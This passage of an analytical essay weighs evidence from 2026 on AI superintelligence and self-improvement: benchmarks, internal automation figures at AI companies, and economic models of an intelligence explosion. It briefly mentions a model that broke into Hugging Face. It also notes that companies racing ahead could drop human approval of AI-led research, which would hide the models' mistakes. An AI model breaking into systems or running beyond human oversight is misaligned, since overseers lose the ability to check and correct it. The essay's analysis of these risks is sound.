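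In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based the human times on a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. If those people were slower than typical professionals, every horizon is too long. He also notes that METR acknowledged its original tasks differed from ordinary work, because all of them could be scored automatically, none involved dealing with other agents, and very few punished mistakes. Lee notes that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

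### Real work inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have measured how well their own AI agents do the work that staff give them. Naam calculates from these results that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the models' benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

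Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If the company figures use expert time throughout, a tenfold correction would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The benchmark figure is also an estimate, extrapolated from a general capability score. Naam has good evidence that benchmarks overstate performance on real work, but the exact size of the gap is doubtful.

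OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, shows how much AI agents' results vary within one profession. In October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching the runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates from the same data of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI estimated these rates for its own product, and they cover only work that its researchers chose to give to an agent.

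Earlier in the year, AI did much worse on a wider range of jobs. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) noted in April that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Better models have come out since, so the failure rate in December is probably lower. But even after a large improvement, AI could still be failing at most of these projects.

### Research without an answer key

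METR's November assessment also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The staff are well qualified to judge the designs because creating such tests is their job. The philosophy task is a less certain measure because philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good.

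Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on something closer to a complete research project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

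The comparison is demanding because the judges were specialists who had already worked on the same question. They may also have preferred their own approach to an equally good alternative. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and more capable models appeared within months. Still, the result fits METR's, since the agents could do the technical work but did not produce research that experts accepted.

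A third test measured how much progress agents made instead of whether they passed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, enough for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original.

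### Unfamiliar games, persuasion and biology

AI has done much better on some tests that seemed designed to expose its weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by experiment, and are scored on how efficiently they do so compared with people. Human testers can solve every game, though any one person may not be able to solve them all. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%.

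GPT-6 Astra took the test on 3 September with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a score of 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The model scored 99.9% on a second harness, which let it use OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to it as it works. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the 99.9% score is better evidence of what a customer could get from the whole system, provided that the same features are available outside the test.

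Either score is a remarkable advance in six months. But the games are scored against human performance, so 99.9% shows that Astra can match people at learning small games quickly, not that it far exceeds them. ARC Prize does not even claim that Astra is an AGI. The games also leave out most of what makes a new job hard to learn, such as vague instructions and colleagues who want different things.

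Persuasion provides some of the strongest evidence of superhuman ability outside mathematics. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This is evidence that AI can exceed people even at tasks where a computer can't mark the answers. But persuasion is only one social skill, and an AI that can get a donation from a stranger might still be bad at settling a dispute between two people it has to work with for years.

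The best-controlled evidence in biology is also the most out of date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work with either AI models or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group finished the main sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners, so it does not directly compare AI with biologists. It also used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models.

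Newer results are more impressive but have no control group. Thompson lists a case from October 2026 in which an internal Claude model designed proteins to neutralise scorpion venom, directed by five investment researchers with almost no background in biology. A laboratory made 211 of the designs. Of these, 17 bound to their target, the best two about as tightly as known antibodies. The randomised trial showed that access to AI did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025. The venom project doesn't contradict that result because it involved a different skill. It suggests that a year later beginners could get useful designs from AI if professionals did the laboratory work.

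### Driving and household chores

LeCun argues against Musk that a superintelligence should be able to do what ordinary people find easy. According to El Cronista, he pointed out that no car can drive itself in all conditions and said that robots cannot match what an eight-year-old does without any training. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but they do not refute his point about cars because they run only in areas and conditions that their operators have chosen.

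Robots have improved since he began making this argument, though mostly on prepared tasks. Thompson's list includes a Google DeepMind system that controlled a humanoid robot at Mercedes-Benz plants in November 2026. The robot sorted metal brackets into trays with a 96% success rate. With the same system, success at packing pastries with tongs rose from 5% to 100%. In Shanghai, six humanoid robots ran a convenience store for 24 hours, but their maker has not said how often they made mistakes. None of these demonstrations shows a robot walking into an unfamiliar kitchen and finding the cups, as a child can.

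The usual reply to LeCun is that superintelligence is about thinking, as it is for Good, Bostrom and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, so a machine that cannot fold laundry could still qualify, just as a paralysed physicist can be a genius.

This reply answers LeCun's point about robot hands, but he also said that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. Learning a new skill from little experience is a cognitive ability, and the framework of Morris and colleagues explicitly includes it. LeCun's opponents can point out that the teenager has already spent 17 years watching things move and learning to control a body, so the 20 hours only complete a long period of training. They can add that most definitions of ASI are based on how well a system performs, regardless of how much practice it needed.

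Both points are fair, but the amount of practice a system needs matters when a task is new. A system that needs millions of examples cannot learn a job that has only a few dozen, as may be the case with a company's internal procedures or a rare disease. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models have become much better at learning from little experience in simple artificial worlds, but LeCun's examples are still good evidence that they cannot yet do so in the physical world.

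### The first day at the job

According to The Week, Bostrom compared current AI to a recruit who is always on the first day at the job because it lacks continual learning. Training sets a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use does not change them. The model keeps what it picks up during a task only in its *context*, the text it can take into account at one time, so the next task starts from the same weights.

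Developers have two main ways to reduce this problem. They can enlarge the context or give the model a memory tool, which saves notes to a file and loads the relevant ones later. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same weights, and the main difference was how the harness managed the model's context. Notes also have an advantage over human memory, because thousands of copies of a model can read a lesson a second after one copy writes it down.

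A larger context mostly postpones the problem. One million tokens hold about 750,000 words, which is 83 hours of talk at a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, or about two working weeks. Someone who has been in a job for five years has heard far more than that and has seen which decisions turned out badly. A context ten times as large would cover less than half a year of work.

Memory tools last longer, but notes preserve some things better than others. A file can record that a client dislikes phone calls, but it is less clear that it can hold an experienced editor's sense that a chapter is going wrong. In *Situation Perception*, Yuan and Chua (2026) argue that ASI requires a memory that compresses experience into reusable concepts, and a system that chooses its own experiments and revises its beliefs. One of their examples is a game in which water is dangerous on one level and safe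 on the next. A player should change its general idea of what water does instead of adding a second note that contradicts the first. The paper explains what might be missing, but it contains no experiments to show that current models with good memory tools lack it.

An employer could test Bostrom's objection by giving an AI system with a memory tool and a newly hired person the same job for six months, then comparing how much each improved between the first week and the last. If the system improved as much as the person, it would not matter that its weights had stayed the same. Retraining does not replace this kind of learning, because a new version of a model may know more science but has not learned from a particular employer's mistakes. On the present evidence, memory tools have weakened the objection for work that people can describe in words, but have not answered it for skills that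 take months of practice.

The objection also matters more for some definitions than others. Genewein and colleagues compare a system's achievements with those of thousands of experts who have ten years to learn, so a system that cannot accumulate experience would be at a serious disadvantage. Thompson calls Claude Opus 4.6 an early ASI model while conceding that it lacks continual learning.

### How both sides can be right about the facts

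AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, so both sides of the argument can cite true examples. The scores in the illustration below are invented, and 100 is the level of a good human expert.

| Domain | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 150 | 400 |
| Programming | 120 | 250 |
| Persuasion | 110 | 150 |
| Learning a job over several months | 40 | 40 |
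| **Average** | **105** | **210** |

The average doubles, so a journalist could accurately report that AI has gone from slightly better than experts to more than twice as good. But the later model is no better than the earlier one at the last task, and is still worse at it than an ordinary employee. Someone like Musk can cite the first row and someone like LeCun the fourth, and both can be factually correct. If a definition requires a lead in every domain, whether a system meets it depends only on its lowest score.

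AI abilities are uneven because *reinforcement learning*, a method developers use to improve models, works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that other skills may not have sped up in the same way.

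Benchmark designers also prefer tasks with checkable answers, because these are easy to score. So the tasks easiest to test tend to be the ones developers have trained models to do. A large collection of benchmarks can therefore look broad and still miss weaknesses that training hasn't fixed. Persuasion is a partial exception, because AI does very well at it even though measuring it requires people.

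Progress can also be uneven from one version to the next. In *AI #197*, in December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. This is one user's opinion, but it illustrates why it is a mistake to combine the best results of several models and attribute them all to "AI", as arguments about breadth often do. Most definitions of ASI apply to a single system, and no single system has produced all the results described above.

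### Checklists and who marks them

A checklist seems a natural way to test breadth, because it can include many kinds of achievement. Thompson's has 50 items, and he records evidence for them as it appears. His entries suggest that AI can succeed at more than coding and mathematics. By November 2026 they included the structure of a particle found in bacteria, two solved problems about black holes, and viruses that AI designed to kill bacteria and doctors gave to a patient.

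Thompson's list has three weaknesses as a test of superintelligence. He decides himself whether an item counts, and many of his entries rely on announcements by the company whose model did the work. The third weakness is that some claims, such as those about a new drug or material, may take years to check. In November he listed a Maya site that 48 AI agents had apparently discovered in Mexico, then, to his credit, openly withdrew the entry because archaeologists had mapped the site in 2025. That mistake came to light because an earlier paper existed.

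The items are also vague. "First new discovery" could mean a minor finding or a new theory of gravity. The most serious problem is that the list records only successes. It would look the same whether AI had succeeded at every experiment anyone tried or at one in a thousand. It therefore can't show that a system has no large gaps, which a test of breadth needs to establish.

As a shortcut, Thompson also considers a model likely to be an ASI if it scores above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and above 90% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to pass, in February 2026, with 53.1% and 91.3%. Thompson lists 65% as the GPQA score of human experts in the relevant field, which the model clearly beat. But both of its scores also exceed the ceilings he lists for the exams, 51.3% and 80%, so either those ceilings are too low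 or something other than ability contributed to the scores. Both exams consist of academic questions with set answers, and a high score is weak evidence of ability on the freelance projects that AI was still failing two months later.

The list by Marcus and Brundage is more specific, but somebody still has to decide whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar. A convincing checklist would also name independent judges beforehand, count failed attempts and include tasks chosen by people who expect AI to fail.

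### Verdict on breadth

Judged on breadth alone, no AI system in December 2026 is a superintelligence as Good, Bostrom, Morris and colleagues, or Genewein and colleagues use the term. AI's successes now extend well beyond mathematics, and the persuasion result makes it hard to argue that they are limited to tasks a computer can grade. Current systems are much closer to Thompson's lower standard, but the research results and the failures on real work suggest that they fall short of it too.

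Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows a few exceptions, which could include AI systems' remaining weaknesses in driving or laundry. Their weaknesses in choosing a good research question, judging work that has no answer key and getting better at a job over several months are too broad to count as exceptions, because nearly every profession depends on at least one of these skills.

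## Whether AI is now improving itself

Good's argument requires only that an AI system can design better machines, so a system might set off an intelligence explosion even if it cannot drive a car or settle a quarrel. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running scored experiments, and current models are strongest at tasks like these. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". A month earlier, Axios had reported that leading figures in AI believed machines were beginning to speed up their own development.

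### Assistance, acceleration and explosion

People who say that AI is improving itself may mean any of three things. The weakest is *assistance*, in which AI does some of the work of AI research, much as engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. *Acceleration* means that AI progresses faster than it would without this help. If research doubles in speed and stays there, ten years of progress takes five. In *self-sustaining acceleration*, the only one of the three that is an intelligence explosion, faster research produces models that speed up research further, and progress keeps getting faster without more people or chips.

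The last term comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which adopts it because writers use "recursive self-improvement" in incompatible ways. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists list some of these uses. Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the phrase to any feedback from AI to its own improvement. The researcher Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic require a process that runs without people. Amodei's statement is almost certainly true in Musk's sense, but it would be premature in the sense used by his colleagues Favaro and Clark.

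### How much each improvement must bring

Acceleration sustains itself only if the research capacity that better AI adds outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress. Economists summarise this balance in a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. *Software efficiency* is the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do, and *cumulative research effort* is all the research done on the problem so far, measured for example in researcher-years.

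If A is efficiency and R is cumulative effort, the definition gives:

$$A = cR^{\,r}$$

Here c is a constant. To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work twice as fast. The time for each doubling therefore changes by this factor:

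$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

The factor is below 1 when r is above 1. The earlier equation for growth with diminishing returns has the same dividing line, because r is 1 divided by that equation's β. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All further doublings fit within |
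|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 16 months | 39 months | No limit |
| 1.0 | As long as the last | 12 months | 12 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 11 months | 7.6 months | 110 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 8.6 months | 3.2 months | 43 months |

If r is 0.7, progress slows down even when AI does all of its own research. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion, although Good wrote as if it were. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the second arrives only about a month sooner than it would at a steady pace. Infinitely many doublings would take 12 / (1 − 0.89), or about 110 months. The equation would fail before then, but it could describe several years of accelerating progress first.

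The model describes a growing number of AI researchers, not increasingly intelligent ones, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion". Extra copies of a mediocre researcher may add little, but a company could also use the gains to train a more intelligent model.

### What r might be

On 28 September 2026, a group of 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, published the most prominent assessment of whether such an explosion is likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress would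 slow down.

The central values may also be too high. Ho and Whitfill count the people who publish papers in each area, but companies also bought far more computing power over the same years. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, an estimate based on people overstates the researchers' contribution. Other errors make the estimates too low. For example, most leave out gains from the later stages of training and from better tools. Cunningham and colleagues treat computing power as part of research effort. Their best guess is about 1, almost exactly on the dividing line, because effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year.

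Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster about 17 months after full automation. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency and make each doubling take 0.76 times as long as the last. Progress accelerates faster in this calculation than in the formula above with the average r of about 1.4, because they also assume that doubling the research workforce multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. That assumption is surprising, because growth models normally assume that twice as many researchers produce at most twice as much, and Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work as a reason to expect less. If doubling the workforce only doubles the rate of progress and r is unchanged, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last, and progress becomes ten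 times faster after about 23 months.

Most people would still call a tenfold acceleration within two years an explosion, but both versions depend on extending an equation far beyond the data. In the 17-month version, efficiency becomes infinite less than two months after progress reaches ten times its present speed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation must fail before then, and that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year.

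### Chips, experiments and the slowest step

The r model assumes that AI researchers need only time to think, but they also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, they would wait a long time to run their experiments.

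More efficient software would shorten the queue only if small experiments remained informative. Suppose an experiment is useful only if it uses at least 1% as much computing as the largest training run the laboratory can afford. Better software lets the same chips do more in both, so the laboratory can still run only about a hundred experiments with the computing that one large run uses. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in this way. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials, and AI might help them do it better.

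Better algorithms may also require more chips to be useful. Some techniques bring large gains in big training runs but almost none in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an improvement helps only while there is enough training compute to exploit it. AI would then stop improving soon after the supply of compute stopped growing, no matter how good the new algorithms were.

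A third limit is the bottleneck problem that Thorstad raised, which the uneven abilities of current models make more likely. If AI can improve only one of two processes needed to train a model, the result may be what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Progress accelerates while AI improves that process, then slows when the other one becomes the limit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. Someone who measured only the first weeks of the harvest would overestimate how much fruit the robots could reach.

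In METR's NanoGPT experiment, agents achieved much smaller gains than people would have for the same money, which is consistent with this account. The Decoder adds that the agents began from a record that volunteers had already improved 78 times, so few easy improvements remained. The volunteers themselves spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

None of these limits rules out an explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI could match expert researchers using the same computing power as today's models, one company's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the figure could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 a model uses to do a day of human research. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so even an AI workforce held back by a shortage of chips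 might achieve far more than they do. But the calculation assumes expert-level AI researchers, which do not yet exist.

### What the companies count

AI companies have published many figures about their own use of AI, and nearly all have risen steeply. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by Claude rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that an amended filing in November for Anthropic's share sale put the figure above 90% for September. The figure is good evidence of assistance, but it is now too close to 100% to show much further increase.

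According to the same filing, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's staff also grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If the number of engineers grew in proportion, the company was producing over 200 times as much code as before. Nobody claims that AI progress has become anything like 200 times faster. Code takes engineers little effort when a model writes it, so they ask for code that they would not have bothered to write by hand. In an October report on Anthropic's workforce, the company's economists and their colleagues also warn that more code is not necessarily better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

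Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more relevant than a measure of code alone because it also covers research. It measures the share of research and development that Claude "leads", which Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes on its own with only high-level human supervision, and give its share as 1% in March and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in the models' judgement could affect both the work and its rating.

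The index's rise from 1% to 26% in five months could have a modest effect on the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. In practice AI also speeds up the work that people lead, so the real gain may be larger, though the index alone doesn't show by how much.

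Anthropic also has a more demanding test, which is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company does not appear to have announced that any model has passed. A pass would show that AI had sped up progress, but not that the pace would keep rising.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. A chart in the company's report, which Willison reproduced, shows that the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues cite another OpenAI figure, which shows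 that the share of research computing used to run AI for coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Both figures measure the resources OpenAI puts into research rather than what the research produces. They do suggest that its researchers find the agents useful, since companies rarely spend this much on tools that do not help.

The best evidence that AI can do more than write code comes from tests of research decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published studies in one benchmark in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. This is some evidence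 that AI's judgement is improving, but choosing the next step in a project a person has started is easier than deciding which project is worth starting.

### Where people still hold up the work

Other figures from Anthropic show that its research is far from running on its own. Its October report found that AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's instruction or approval, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The company had already found in June that code review, which people still did, had become its slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

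These delays are evidence against an explosion in progress, because a process that waits for people four-fifths of the time cannot run much faster than people can respond. If the company no longer required people to approve anything, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time. A company in a close race would be tempted to stop checking some of the work, and research could then accelerate suddenly without any improvement in the models. The models' mistakes would also be harder to notice.

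Anthropic describes its position more cautiously than Amodei's phrase suggests. According to The Decoder, the company considers three futures possible: progress may stall, efficiency may keep rising while people still set the direction, or AI may take over its own development completely. Anthropic places itself in the second. In its November filing, however, it told investors that its internal use of Claude "compounds these gains, continuously accelerating our pace of development". A company selling shares has a reason to describe its growth as compounding, although it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors.

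*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if AI does more of the work of developing AI, that does not by itself show that improvements are speeding up later ones. To tell whether they are, an observer has to look at how fast AI is improving.

### The view from outside

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index measures the results of research, unlike the companies' figures. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI's later figures, which run to September 2026, show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. So AI progress sped up in 2024 but has been roughly steady since, including in the months when Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code.

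Known trends can explain a slope of this size. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises by about 15 points when *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows tenfold. They cite estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold. Together, these imply almost exactly tenfold growth a year, or about 15 points on the index. If training compute still grows four- or fivefold a year, as it did until 2024, the expected slope is 16 to 18 points a year, slightly steeper than the observed slope. This check is rough, but it leaves no extra acceleration to attribute to AI improving itself.

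The index could miss an acceleration that has just begun. Agents took over much of the coding during 2026, and a model released in September may reflect research from many months earlier. The index also responds weakly to faster progress in algorithms. If algorithms improved twice as fast, their yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold, but the index's slope would rise only from about 15 points a year to 22. It might take most of a year to distinguish that increase from a run of good releases.

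In a September post called *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam was sceptical and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures fit that reading less well, since its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. But a higher success rate only makes the agents more useful. An intelligence explosion should change the pace of progress, and Epoch's index shows a steady pace, so Naam's question is still a fair one.

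### Does each gain pay for the next?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to test for self-sustaining acceleration. The r model describes a future in which AI does all the research, while their model also covers the present, when people and AI share the work. They ask whether a small improvement in AI adds enough to research to produce another improvement of the same size.

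Gaining one point on Epoch's index requires about 15% better algorithms if training compute stays the same. Since research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, that improvement requires about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research as a whole 15% more productive.

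The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, which is below the threshold of 15%. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

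Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. People also tend to report how much AI speeds up their own tasks. Research as a whole speeds up less, because it also needs computing power.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has probably been increasing. The threshold is also uncertain. It is based on an r of 1, but with an r of 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, it would fall to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would be just enough. That combination is doubtful, because the higher estimate counts only people as research effort while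 the threshold also counts chips, but a small change in the assumptions could reverse the conclusion.

METR's note calls the calculation "very loose" and says its writers cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they expect it to be close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this conclusion, so it adds less support than the long list of prominent names suggests. Clark and Pachocki still add some support, because both are senior people at companies with a commercial interest in dramatic claims, and they put their names to a statement that the explosion has not begun.

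The evidence to December 2026 therefore shows beyond reasonable doubt that AI assists AI development. It has probably also sped up development inside the companies, although the size of the effect is uncertain and Epoch's index does not yet show it. There is no good evidence that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Amodei and Cunningham could agree on all of this, since a feedback loop can be "starting" long before it is strong enough to sustain itself.

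An intelligence explosion could also begin without extending to most of the work people care about. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. AI might become very good at making training cheaper while remaining poor at nursing or management, because better algorithms do not supply the data needed to learn those jobs. The singularity in Good's sense might then arrive without superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. However, a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from a few examples, which would quickly spread the gains to other kinds of work.

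### Can a frozen model improve itself?

Riemer and Peter reject the idea that current AI improves itself. Their essay, republished by the University of Sydney as *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), starts from the fact that using a model does not change its weights, so the model that broke into Hugging Face did not improve by doing so. To improve it, people must start another training run, with new data, thousands of chips and a great deal of energy.

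An intelligence explosion does not require any single model to change, because improvement across model generations is enough. Good's ultraintelligent machine designs a better machine but may itself stay unchanged. Similarly, species evolve through differences between generations, although animals do not rewrite their own genes. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also defines recursive self-improvement as continued gains across a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

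Riemer and Peter anticipate part of this reply. They accept that models generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but say that people always start the loop these improvements belong to. Whether people start the loop matters a great deal for control but much less for speed. If AI did all the research for the next model and a manager only had to approve the training run, the approval might delay the work by a day. They also claim that new training requires human-curated data, which is less true than it used to be because reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming.

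The objection is strongest as a point about time. If a model cannot learn while it works, the AI workforce improves only when a new version is ready, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. By their figures, the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about eight months, efficiency would therefore have to double faster than such a run could finish. Developers could respond by improving an existing model in smaller steps or by speeding up training. If neither worked, each new generation might still be much better than the last, but generations would arrive at a fixed interval and the acceleration would be weaker than the equations imply.

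### Readings that would show an explosion

If research staff and chips were held constant, the clearest sign of an intelligence explosion would be successively shorter doubling times for software efficiency. Three doublings that took 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months would match Chan and colleagues' forecast, while three that took 4.5 months each would show rapid progress without an explosion. One short doubling would not be enough evidence, because it could be a temporary speedup.

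No company will hold its staff and chips constant to test whether AI is improving itself, so researchers have to estimate the effect of adding staff and chips and subtract it. This requires figures that companies mostly keep secret, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on spending on agents. Without such figures, outsiders could mistake the effect of a burst of spending on chips for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's revenue, for example, was 86 times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2024, giving it more money for chips.

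If growth in Epoch's index sped up from 15 points a year to 22 and then held steady, that would be evidence of acceleration. If growth kept speeding up, to 30 and then 45 points a year, while chips and staff grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence of an explosion. A company could also run a randomised trial, giving some research teams its newest model while others kept the previous one. If the newer model scored one point higher and its teams got 15% more research done, the feedback would have reached Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. The trial would have to measure useful results, such as reductions in training cost, because the teams with the better model would almost certainly write more code even if their research went no faster.

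## Whether economic growth and work show a singularity

Economists who look for a singularity measure the output of the whole economy, because AI research could speed up for years without changing anything for a builder or a nurse. In economics, a singularity is growth that keeps accelerating because machines have replaced human labour, which limits how much an economy can produce. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, sets the threshold at 20%, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

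### Why replacing labour could speed up growth

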